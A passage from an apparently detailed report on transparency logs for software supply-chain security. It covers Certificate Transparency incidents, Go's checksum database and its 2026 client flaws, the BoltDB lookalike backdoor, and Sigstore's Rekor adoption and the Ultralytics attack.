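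Published source code is not always enough either. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Compiled code is another obstacle, even in open-source packages. Dietrich and White had to exclude 1,731 of their 12,180 releases for containing compiled components, and Solarin and colleagues found that Python packages with such components verified much less often than others. Rebuilding would also help most with compiled components, since a person can read a package's Python code but can't easily read machine code.

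## The record of Certificate Transparency

Few software logs are compulsory, so the best evidence of the effects of compulsory logging comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs of website certificates. Its first specification dates from 2013.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as example.com. Certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a browser connects to a website, it checks that a trusted authority signed the site's certificate and that the site holds the matching private key. Someone who controls the network and has a false certificate can pose as the site and read everything the visitor sends.

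A trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any domain, so an attacker who captures one authority can impersonate sites that have never dealt with it. Browsers accept the certificate because its signature is valid, which is the same problem as with a captured publisher.

### The DigiNotar break-in

CT grew out of a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to *Black Tulip*, a report for the Dutch government by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and produced the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar found out on July 19, when a broken automatic test started working again and showed certificates that didn't match the company's records. The company revoked the false certificates it could find and believed it had contained the break-in.

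DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites, and an attacker used it in August to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. On August 28 a Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. The browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and had rejected this one. The investigators counted victims at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

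Hoogstraaten's team identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more, because DigiNotar kept its records on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of them. A public log keeps a record of certificates outside the authority's own systems. If browsers had required logging in 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the false Google certificate to public logs before using it, and Google could have found it there without waiting for a victim to complain.

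### From submission to the browser

A certificate now usually passes through these steps:

1. The authority checks the applicant and prepares a precertificate, which contains the same data as the final certificate in a different format.
2. It sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry.
3. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
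4. The browser checks the authority's signature and the logs' signatures. Many browsers require promises from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).
5. Monitors read the logs and tell domain owners about new certificates for their domains.

The browser therefore receives a promise of inclusion rather than a proof. With the older logs, it may accept a certificate a day or more before any monitor can find it. The designers accepted this delay because certificate authorities would otherwise have had to wait for the logs before issuing certificates.

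A dishonest log could also sign a promise and never add the entry. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, explains that browsers ask for promises from several logs to guard against an authority that colludes with one of them. If any of those logs is honest, the certificate still becomes public. Programs called auditors check whether the logs have kept their promises, and browser makers can stop trusting a log that has broken one.

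### Symantec's test certificates

On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, and Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery on September 18 in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. The precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, a type that requires a more thorough check of the applicant's identity and that Chrome had required to be logged since January of that year. Symantec had made the precertificate during an internal test, and it was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

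Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

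Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by the maker of Firefox, dates the first of these test certificates to April 2009. The practice went on for more than five years before Chrome required any logging. Google discovered it less than nine months after that requirement took effect.

An outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, made the next discovery. On January 19, 2017, he reported four certificates for example.com that Symantec had issued on July 14, 2016. *Symantec*, Wilson's entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, reproduces his message. Ayer had asked ICANN, which owns example.com, and it had not authorised the certificates. He also listed others that looked wrong. Two of them each covered eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners. Many gave "test" as both the organisation and its town, with Korea as the country. In *Issue T*, a reply to Mozilla's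 questions, Symantec said Ayer had found roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities.

The example.com certificates came ten months after Google's first discovery and six weeks after its logging requirement took effect. Publicity had not stopped the careless testing, and another six months passed before anyone reported the certificates.

Investigators traced the problem to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name, and eventually confirmed 127 bad certificates. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise its partners, but CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money. The logs contained no record of the overrides or the inadequate audits, but they gave outsiders enough evidence to demand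 answers from Symantec, and those answers revealed both problems.

In July 2017 browser makers agreed to phase out Symantec's certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) cited a "continuing pattern of issues" over several years. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018. Chrome 70 removed trust in the others in stages from that October, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

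Symantec lost a business over the affair, which is good evidence that exposure can be expensive. But three years passed between the first discovery and the final removal, and Symantec had been careless rather than malicious. Its employees made no effort to disguise what they were doing, and an organisation named "test" is easy to search for. A spy who needed one false certificate would choose plausible details and request it only once.

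### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve similar certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, but nobody raised the alarm for a year and a half. That address belongs to a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Someone who impersonated the service could see which sites people visited and send them to false ones.

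Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes, but one remained valid for 103 days. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it could not confirm Fina's statement that the private keys had never left Fina's control.

The first certificate dated from February 18, 2024, and the first public alarm was a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's security reporting channel, on September 2 and early on September 3, but Cloudflare's staff mishandled both reports. The right team learned of it later on September 3 from a public mailing list. That day, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's security list that three of the certificates were still valid.

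Cloudflare then notified Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, and Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours later. Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Once people were looking, they also found other suspicious Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and several for addresses that exist only inside private networks.

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs CT logs and offers its customers a monitoring service. It gave three reasons for its failure:

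- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- Its alerts were not filtered well enough, and it had too many domains and certificates for staff to review them all by hand.
- Because of all these unnecessary alerts, it had not turned alerts on for all of its domains.

Better filtering would have helped with all but the first problem, which was a plain gap in the software.

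Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that look up domain names do not require certificates to be logged, so an attacker who targeted them could have used an unlogged certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's and Android's software did not trust Fina by default. Fina had submitted the certificates to the logs even though the software most exposed to an attack did not require it. An updater that encourages logging without requiring it would have the same weakness, because an attacker could keep a malicious release out of a log that still recorded the publisher's ordinary mistakes.

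### How much monitors miss

Few domain owners could read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021) that even the smallest sufficient set of logs produced about 28 gigabytes of new entries a day in 2018. By 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million entries a day. Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service and have to trust it to find everything.

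Li and colleagues tested five such services in October 2018. They searched for certificates belonging to 6,000 websites, combined the results, and checked what each service had left out. None returned a complete list for every site. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, found that between 12.6% and 52.3% of certificates were missing, depending on the service.

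These figures are disputed. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a CT mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem. Ayer, who replied, had an interest in the answer because he runs SSLMate, one of the services in the study. He said that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and had used an experimental address instead of the documented one. He said they had also counted certificates from untrusted authorities, which browsers would reject anyway, and precertificates that SSLMate deliberately omits when it lists the final certificate. According to Ayer, the researchers could not name any valid certificate that SSLMate had missed.

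If he is right, the study overstated the failures of at least one service, and the 52.3% figure is a poor guide to the risk. The test is also eight years old.

Sun and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they looked for the causes. In a 52-day trial in early 2020, their program compared the results of six services and found 14 potential flaws. Entrust's search service, for example, distinguished capital from small letters, although browsers do not. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and Facebook would not have found it by searching for "www.facebook.com". The attacker would have had to know of the flaw, and the victim to rely on that service, but a targeted attack could meet both conditions. Cloudflare's failure to send alerts for numerical addresses was a similar flaw.

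Owners can reduce the risk by using several monitors, since two independent programs are less likely to have the same flaw. Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers" that would routinely compare the monitors' results. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a variant with receipts that could be used to show that a monitor had failed to raise an alarm. Without something like this, a customer who receives no alarms can't easily tell whether nobody issued a false certificate or the monitor missed one.

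### The logs in 2026

Browsers, not laws, make logging compulsory. Li and colleagues report that Chrome and Apple's platforms began to enforce it in 2018. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but these browsers will not trust it, so even an authority that dislikes the publicity has a commercial reason to log. Many programs other than browsers still accept unlogged certificates.

Some operators are moving to tiled logs, which they call static logs. These close the gap between promising to include an entry and including it. Aas notes that a static log's timestamp also gives the entry's position in the log, which would make it easier for browsers to request an inclusion proof themselves one day. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on February 28, 2026. By September, its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* listed only static logs and described the older ones as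 "formerly" in operation.

Other authorities have been slower to move. In Valsorda, in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, the designer of static logs published daily counts of the logs that large authorities were using in 2026:

| Authority | Logs it mainly used |
|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | An even spread, with a preference for static logs since March 27 |
| Google Trust Services | A mix of older logs |
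| Sectigo | Google and Sectigo |
| GoDaddy | Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare |
| DigiCert | Google and DigiCert |

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, built the dashboard, and Valsorda said he had not seen the code, so small differences in its counts may not mean much. The overall pattern agrees with other accounts. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, wrote that five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) had warned that very few logs held most certificates.

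This concentration weakens the protection against collusion. DigiCert issues certificates and records many of them in its own logs. If browsers require promises from two logs, someone who captured DigiCert's authority and its logs would need the help of only one other operator to hide a certificate. An attacker who captured an authority that runs no logs would have to capture or persuade two operators.

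CT also makes certificates harder to issue when logs fail. An authority must collect enough promises from logs before it can issue a certificate, so Ristić calls the logs a bottleneck. He knew of no worldwide outage caused by CT, but logs had had database faults and run into storage limits, and operators had been forced to retire some logs. The load on the logs will grow, because from March 2029 certificates will last at most 47 days and websites will have to renew them more often. A software publisher that required entries in several logs would face the same risk, and an attacker who wanted to delay a security fix could try to take the logs offline.

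Two small organisations, IPng Networks and Valsorda's firm Geomys, already run static logs. They began to receive a visible share of Let's Encrypt's certificates when it changed its preferences in March. Spreading other certificates more widely depends on the large certificate authorities, and Valsorda asked whether they had run into problems with static logs.

Somebody also has to keep the old records. Google keeps copies of many closed logs, but Valsorda (2025) argues in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* that it can't be expected to do so for ever. He proposed storing them at the Internet Archive and, as a trial, uploaded a 2018 DigiCert log of about 91 million entries, which took up 61 gigabytes. Expired certificates mainly interest historians and investigators, but old software may stay in use for decades, so a log of releases would need a firmer plan for its records.

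### Who could recognise a bad release

CT works best when domain owners check the logs, because they know which certificates they requested. Google could be certain in 2015 that the google.com precertificate was unauthorized. Ayer had to ask ICANN about example.com, and he could only suspect that the certificates for test.com and the other test domains were unauthorized. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that nobody can prove from the log alone that an authority should not have issued a certificate, although anyone can prove cryptographically that a log has deleted an entry.

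A software publisher whose key has been stolen is in a similar position to Google in 2015, but the comparison doesn't hold when the attacker controls the publisher itself. A false certificate harms the domain owner rather than the authority that signed it, so the domain owner has a reason to check the authority's work, and knows enough to do so. A software publisher signs its own releases, and the users who would be harmed by a bad one don't know which releases it intended to make. Rebuilders can do part of the domain owner's checking, but only if they can get the source.

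A certificate is also easier to read than a software release. It includes the domain name, and often the organisation, so a bad one can look odd even to a stranger. Ayer found his first clues by reading names. The bare digest of a release offers no such clues. But publishing more detail can expose private information. The 2018 study of CT found that the logs revealed domain names that their owners might have wanted to keep private, and that people used these names to scan for targets, some of them probably with bad intentions. A software publisher might likewise want to hide the names of unreleased products or private test versions.

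Software releases should in one way be easier to monitor than certificates. A publisher may make a few releases a week, whereas CT monitors have to process millions of certificates a day. Cloudflare missed the Fina certificates partly because it had so many legitimate ones to check. An unexplained entry would be much easier to notice in a list of fifty releases.

A software publisher would be harder to punish for what people found in a transparency log than a certificate authority. Browser makers could remove Symantec because websites could get certificates from other authorities, and even then the browser makers allowed more than a year for the change. If a phone maker signed an unexplained version of its operating system, no outside company could make the phones stop trusting the phone maker's key. Customers who wanted to leave would have to buy a different phone.

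## The record of the Go checksum database

Go is a programming language developed at Google. Its checksum database is a transparency log of Go libraries and, like Certificate Transparency, is compulsory by default. The go command, which downloads libraries and compiles programs, looks up each new library in the log and stops if the download doesn't match. *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) announced on August 29, 2019 that the log was ready, and the go command has used it since version 1.13.

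Go's libraries, called modules, reach users as source code. A module's name usually gives the address of its source, such as github.com/gin-gonic/gin, and the go command fetches the code from there or from a mirror. Google runs the default mirror, which keeps a copy of each open-source module that anyone has requested. The user's machine compiles the code, so nobody needs to rebuild a module to check that it matches its source. The log is meant to let users check that everyone received the same source.

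### A first download

A Go project's go.sum file lists the digests of the modules the project uses. If a later download has a different digest, the go command rejects it. Before 2019, the first download of a module went unchecked because go.sum had no digest for it yet. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed the log to fill this gap. They defined a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets.

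Suppose a developer adds version 1.4.0 of gin, a web framework, in October 2019. The figures below come from *proposal* (FiloSottile, 2018), a public discussion that Valsorda opened under his GitHub name.

1. The go command downloads the module, computes its digest and finds no line for it in go.sum.
2. It asks the log about gin 1.4.0. The reply contains record number 13,914, the expected digests, and a checkpoint for a log of 338,124 entries.
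3. It downloads the tiles it needs and checks the proof that this record is in the log.
4. It checks that the log extends the one in its last saved checkpoint, then saves the newer checkpoint.
5. It compares the expected digest with that of the download. If they match, it adds a line to go.sum and doesn't ask about this version again for this project.

If the developer adds another module a week later, the log must prove that it still contains the first 338,124 entries unchanged. Clearing the downloaded modules does not erase the saved checkpoint. The go command also stops if the log can't supply a digest, so an attacker can't disable the check by blocking the connection.

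The first time someone requests a version, the log's operator fetches it and adds an entry, so authors don't need to sign or submit anything. Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that this is far more practical than asking every author to look after a key, and about as secure, since authors can compare the logged digest with their own code.

### Replacing the code of an old version

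If someone steals a module author's GitHub account and moves the label for version 1.2.3 to malicious code, the log still holds the digest of the original. Developers who use Google's mirror keep getting the original code. Those who download directly from GitHub get the new code, but the go command rejects it because its digest doesn't match. The same check stops GitHub, or someone who has captured it, from sending different code to one developer.

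In *Golang checksum error*, a user tried to install version 1.10.0 of the Temporal library, and Go refused. The message, headed "SECURITY ERROR", warned that someone might have replaced the code at its source. The user could not tell from it whether this was an attack, because the same error appears when a maintainer corrects a mistake and reuses the version number. Some developers wanted to make such changes without causing an error. In the discussion that FiloSottile opened, Cox replied that the system "is meant to catch exactly that."

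The thief can publish the malicious code as version 1.2.4 instead. The log records the first content it receives for each version, malicious or not, so version 1.2.4 gets a valid entry and passes every check.

Users can also bypass the log for private modules, whose names they may not want to send to Google, or for all modules. The go command accepts a project's existing go.sum lines without checking them against the log, so an attacker who can edit go.sum can insert the digest of malicious code. The attacker must still get that code to the victim.

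### Google's three roles

Google runs the log and the default mirror and develops the client. An attacker who captured Google could try to show one developer a split view. Cox and Valsorda relied on the saved checkpoint to make this risky. They also suggested reaching the log through another organisation's mirror, which the attacker would have to capture as well.

Cox and Valsorda considered asking three or five organisations to run separate servers and accepting a module if a majority agreed. They rejected this because it would cost more and would not expose an attacker who had secretly captured a majority. A participant in the public discussion objected that a single server would be a single point of failure. Valsorda, posting as FiloSottile, replied that a compromised log would not be enough, because auditors would detect it.

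His reply assumes that auditors and victims see the same log. Witnesses could help ensure this, and Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists Go's log among those that an early witness network, OmniWitness, followed. Its successor consists of 15 devices held by custodians but all operated by one Google team, TrustFabric. However, the go command doesn't require witness signatures. The client's source code (Go, 2019) specifies a single key for verifying checkpoints, so the client would accept a false checkpoint signed by Google even if every witness refused to sign it.

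### Source Spotter

Andrew Ayer, who reported Symantec's example.com certificates, has audited Go's log since 2020 with a service called Source Spotter. It checks that the log's checkpoints are consistent and that no module version has two entries. As of February 15, 2026, Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* had verified all 50,138,204 entries and listed no violations. This record is good evidence that Google has kept the public log honestly, but it can't show whether the log deterred anyone, because there would also be no violations if nobody had tried to attack.

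A split view shown only to a victim would not appear in Source Spotter's copy. Users can check for one by uploading their saved checkpoint with a one-line command. If the checkpoint conflicts with the public log, Source Spotter publishes it as proof of Google's misconduct. The go command does not upload checkpoints automatically, so the check depends on users remembering to run it.

Authors can also use Source Spotter to watch for versions of their modules that they didn't release, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). This could expose the thief's version 1.2.4. Such monitoring works because the log contains module names in plain text. One participant in the 2019 discussion wanted to store only hashes of the names for privacy, but Valsorda answered that auditors need to read the names.

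### Flaws in the client

In 2026, the Go team fixed three flaws in the client that could have let unlogged code through.

OSV's *CVE-2026-42501* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw fixed in May. If the log's reply contained no entry for the requested module, the go command treated the check as passed. Mirrors can relay the log's replies, so a malicious mirror could send altered code with either an empty reply or a genuine reply about another module.

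The other two fixes came in August. According to OSV's *GO-2026-6179*, the client did not correctly verify every tile against the tiles above it, which again let a malicious mirror supply code that nobody could find in the log. *Go 1.26.6 and Go 1.25.13 are released* (Coopersmith, 2026) forwards the Go team's announcement, which begins with a fix to tlog, Go's code for checking such proofs. The third flaw, described in OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026), meant that the client could accept unauthenticated digests in the log's reply, but exploiting it required a malicious log and mirror working together.

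Source Spotter would not have detected any of these attacks, because the malicious code would never have entered the log. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected by both the May flaw and the tile flaw, so the client may have been vulnerable since 2019. Users with default settings were safe as long as Google's own services returned genuine data. But the log exists partly to protect users when those services don't, and the designers had recommended other organisations' mirrors as an extra safeguard. To look for past tampering, users can delete go.sum and have a repaired client rebuild it from the log.

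### The BoltDB lookalike

BoltDB, a database library at github.com/boltdb/bolt, has 8,367 other Go packages that depend on it. An attacker published a copy at github.com/boltdb-go/bolt with a backdoor that connected to a remote server and ran whatever commands it received. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025), a report for the security company Socket, reconstructs the attack.

| Date | Event |
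|---|---|
| November 2021 | The attacker publishes the malicious version 1.3.1, and Google's mirror stores it |
| Later, on an unknown date | The attacker moves the version's label on GitHub to clean code |
| February 4, 2025 | Socket discloses the backdoor while the mirror is still serving it |
| February 5, 2025 | Go publishes a warning in its vulnerability database |
| After the disclosure | The module disappears from the mirror and GitHub |

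The last row is based on an official statement quoted in Snyk's *Go malicious package alert*. The go command therefore installed the backdoor for more than three years. After the label moved, anyone who inspected the module on GitHub during that time saw harmless code.

Boychenko described this as an abuse of the mirror's permanent copies, though he agreed that the system had worked as intended and that fixed versions were a net benefit. Valsorda instead blames GitHub's website, which displays the code that a label points to now without verifying that it matches the code Go users install. Valsorda's argument is stronger, because the log recorded the malicious digest in 2021 and the copy on the mirror always matched it. If the mirror had followed the label, new users would have received clean code, but an attacker could also have replaced clean code with a backdoor in any other module.

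The stored copy also preserved the evidence, since the attacker could clean up the GitHub page but could not withdraw the file that Socket later examined. Google had also wanted copies to keep modules available. Its *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023) explains that Go's mirror keeps serving a module even if its author deletes the source, and notes that npm once had to restore a deleted package within hours.

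The digest in the log no longer matched the code on GitHub, which was a clue to the attack. In 2018 Valsorda had proposed that outsiders compare log entries with the code at its source. Such a monitor could have found the mismatch as soon as the attacker moved the label, although it would also have raised false alarms when labels were moved for innocent reasons. BoltDB's developers would not have found the lookalike by searching the log for versions under their own name, because it used a different one.

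Valsorda recommends that reviewers read the copy downloaded by the go command instead of the code host's web page. Go's developers are also working on a command that compares a local copy of the source with the log. Authors could use it to check that the first content logged was theirs.

### Both checks on one publisher

Google also applies logging and reproducible builds to the Go toolchain, which consists of the compiler, the go command and related programs. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, the go command has automatically downloaded a newer toolchain when a module needs one. Unlike a module, the toolchain arrives as compiled programs that the user's machine runs immediately. Google publishes toolchain digests in the checksum database. According to Go's source code, the go command normally requires a toolchain to be checked against the log even if the user has turned off the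 check for modules.

Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, explains how the Go team made the toolchain build depend only on the source code. A rebuilder can use any operating system that supports Go and any suitable earlier Go compiler. The team dealt with the usual causes of mismatches, such as dates and folder names, and stopped including code produced by the build machine's C compiler.

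Google builds every release on both a Linux and a Windows machine and publishes it only if the results are identical. This check would expose an attacker who tampered with only one machine. Google also rebuilds the published toolchains every night. Go (2026) reports that the January 19, 2026 run took just over two hours.

None of this would help if the attacker controlled Google, so Ayer extended Source Spotter to check the toolchains independently. When a new toolchain appears in the log, Source Spotter downloads the source, builds it and compares the digests. Ayer (2025) reports in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* that Source Spotter had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since version 1.21.0. A mismatch would therefore be far more alarming for a Go toolchain than for a package on PyPI or npm.

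Ayer also took precautions against Thompson's compiler attack. He started from Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C, and built it with two C compilers on two Linux distributions. He used each result to build a chain of later versions, and the final files were identical every time.

Source Spotter removes the signatures from macOS toolchains before comparing the files, because Apple's computers require a signature that only Google can make. Ayer used Google's code to remove them and at first admitted that he didn't know whether the code could also remove a backdoor. He later studied the file format and became confident in the code.

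Google could still give only Source Spotter a backdoored copy of the source. To make this harder to hide, Ayer publishes the digest of every source archive he builds. He could also use the source code in the logged toolchains, as Cox suggested, or build from Go's public repository, which many developers have copied.

The log can't protect a user's first installation of Go, because the user doesn't yet have a go command to check it. The flaw fixed in May 2026 also affected toolchains downloaded later, since a malicious mirror could get the client to run an altered toolchain that was missing from the log. OSV warned users that they had to upgrade their base installation. Selecting a repaired version through the go command was not enough, because the faulty client would have checked its own replacement.

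## The record of Sigstore's Rekor log

Rekor is a public log of software signatures, part of Sigstore, an open-source project that lets publishers sign releases without managing a key. Unlike Go's checksum database, Rekor accepts entries for any kind of software, and several large registries now support Sigstore's signatures. But the main installers for JavaScript and Python packages don't require a signature or a log entry, so an attacker can often keep a release out of Rekor by not signing it.

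### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore replaces the publisher's permanent signing key with the identity of the automated job that builds a release, usually on a service such as GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the project's repository defines the job. Many registries use this identity for trusted publishing. The maintainer registers a workflow, and the registry then accepts uploads from it without a stored password or token.

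Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by a security company that helped bring Sigstore to PyPI, explains how the signing works:

1. The build job gets a short-lived credential from GitHub that identifies its repository and workflow.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the credential, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the credential and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the repository and workflow.
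4. The job uses the private key to sign an attestation containing the artifact's name and digest. It never needs that key again.
5. It records the signature in Rekor and receives proof of the entry.
6. It uploads the artifact and the attestation to PyPI, which checks that the certificate matches the workflow registered for the project.

An attacker who breaks into a maintainer's laptop will find no signing key there, but one who runs code inside the build job can request a certificate as easily as the real release process can.

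A Rekor entry contains the digest of the signed data, the signature, and the certificate or public key needed to check it, but not the artifact. When npm accepts a package with provenance, it adds its own entry "to keep the registry honest", according to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*.

### What a verifier must check

Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for a repository they control. An attacker could put a malicious copy of a library in a new repository and sign it there, and both the signature and the log entry would be valid. The user's machine therefore needs to know in advance who should have signed. A full check has four parts:

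- Fulcio issued the certificate, and the job signed before it expired.
- The signature is valid and covers this artifact's digest.
- The certificate contains the expected identity, and the expected service vouched for it.
- The proof from Rekor is valid, and the entry is for this signature.

Sigstore's own tool, Cosign, could accept a log entry unrelated to the artifact in versions before 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database. Someone who had captured a publisher's identity could sign a malicious file and attach any existing Rekor entry. The file would pass verification, and the publisher would find no trace of it in the log. The flaws in Go's client had much the same effect.

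Checking the identity is also difficult because the certificate includes the branch or tag of the source code. A project that signs from a new tag for each release has a new identity every time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the identity changes. The rule raised alerts for 125 of 165 packages with at least two signed releases, but for only 23 when it ignored the branch or tag. Most users would be better off checking only the repository and workflow file.

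### Rekor v2

Sigstore released Rekor v2, a redesigned log that publishes its tree as tiles like the newer certificate logs, on October 10, 2025. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log accepts only two types of entry, one for artifacts and one for attestations, and drops nine others. It also adds entries in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for a reply.

Two of the changes leave more work to users. Rekor v2 no longer supplies a signed timestamp, so signers get one from a separate service. Certificates expire soon after signing, and verifiers need the timestamp to check that the signature was made before then. Rekor v2 also has no search index, so a maintainer who wants to find every use of an identity has to read the log or run a program to do it, at least until Sigstore builds its planned new index.

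Sigstore also promised to build witnessing into v2, but at launch this was still to be "implemented soon". NVIDIA, which uses v2 for a project called AICR, describes witnessing as part of the new log. Even if that is now true, Sigstore's clients do not appear to require witness signatures yet, so they remain exposed to a split view.

Most signatures don't go into v2. In 2026 Sigstore abandoned its plan to make v2 the default and said that v1 would remain the default "for the foreseeable future". Switching the default would break older clients, and so will a coming change to quantum-resistant signatures. Sigstore hopes to avoid disrupting users twice. Publishers that manage their own signing can still choose v2.

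### Adoption by registry

GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced the first of these registry programmes, and Sigstore gives dates for the others:

| Registry | Sigstore attestations or signatures since |
|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | April 2023 |
| Homebrew (programs for macOS and Linux) | May 2024 |
| PyPI (Python) | November 2024 |
| Maven Central (Java) | January 2025 |
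| NVIDIA NGC (AI models) | July 2025 |

Adoption grows fastest where maintainers don't have to do extra work. In October 2024, PyPI's standard publishing workflow began creating attestations by default for projects that used trusted publishing. npm did the same when it made trusted publishing generally available, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). PyPI (2025) reports that by the end of 2025, more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing, and more than 20% of that year's file uploads came through it.

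Packages with attestations are still a small part of the registries. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io in May 2026 and found attestations on between 2.0% and 6.6%, depending on the registry. Crates.io has no attestations, so they counted records of trusted publishing there instead.

Santos-Grueiro's figures for npm are much higher, at 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But that study included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, a condition that only 13.7% of the random candidates met in one of its samples. Registries are full of abandoned packages that will never get an attestation. Santos-Grueiro's figures are the better guide for choosing among well-maintained libraries, while the lower ones describe what an installer would face if it had to handle every package.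 Adoption was also negligible on Maven Central, where 0.1% of the sampled releases had Sigstore signatures in October 2026, and low on RubyGems, at 5.9%.

An attestation does not mean that outsiders can rebuild the package, as the rebuilding experiments found.

### When an attestation is missing

`npm install` installs packages even if they lack attestations. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, users must check attestations with a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, after installing the packages, and this command returns an error if attestations are missing or invalid. However, the sample output in npm's *Generating provenance statements* contains no error, although only 74 of the 1,267 packages it covers have verified attestations. The command apparently accepts a package that has never had an attestation. Nothing in npm's instructions suggests that it compares a release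 with earlier ones, so a package whose attestation had disappeared would probably pass too.

npm tightened its defaults in version 12, which it planned for July 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists three changes. Unless the user allows it, npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts, fetches packages from Git repositories or downloads them from arbitrary web addresses. None of the three involves attestations.

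pip, the default installer for Python, doesn't check them either. PyPI verifies an attestation when it receives one, but it also accepts files without any. The standard that introduced attestations, Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram (2024), in *Index support for digital attestations*, makes no recommendation on whether pip should verify them. Trail of Bits acknowledged the gap at launch. It wrote that users still had to trust PyPI to serve attestations honestly, which "isn't an acceptable end state", and it was working on a plugin for pip.

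It also called for installers to record who had signed each package and stop if the signer changed or the signature disappeared. A lock file, which lists the exact packages a project uses, could store the expected signer. InfoQ (2026) reported that pip 26.1 added experimental support for a lock file format that can do this. But neither pip nor uv, a popular alternative, checks the signer before installing yet, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Users can check a file by hand with the pypi-attestations tool.

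Chrome refuses unlogged certificates, but no default installer refuses packages that are missing from Rekor. Users who install a malicious package may therefore have no log entry to look for.

### The Ultralytics releases

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, in two different ways. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains what the attestations contributed, and Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the dates:

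| Version | Published | Route | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4 | Hijacked build workflow | Valid |
| 8.3.42 | December 5 | Hijacked build workflow | Valid |
| 8.3.45 | December 7 | Stolen PyPI token | None |
| 8.3.46 | December 7 | Stolen PyPI token | None |

For the first two versions, the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the project's build job reused. The job then built the malicious code into the release, signed it and uploaded it as usual. Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours and version 8.3.42 for one hour.

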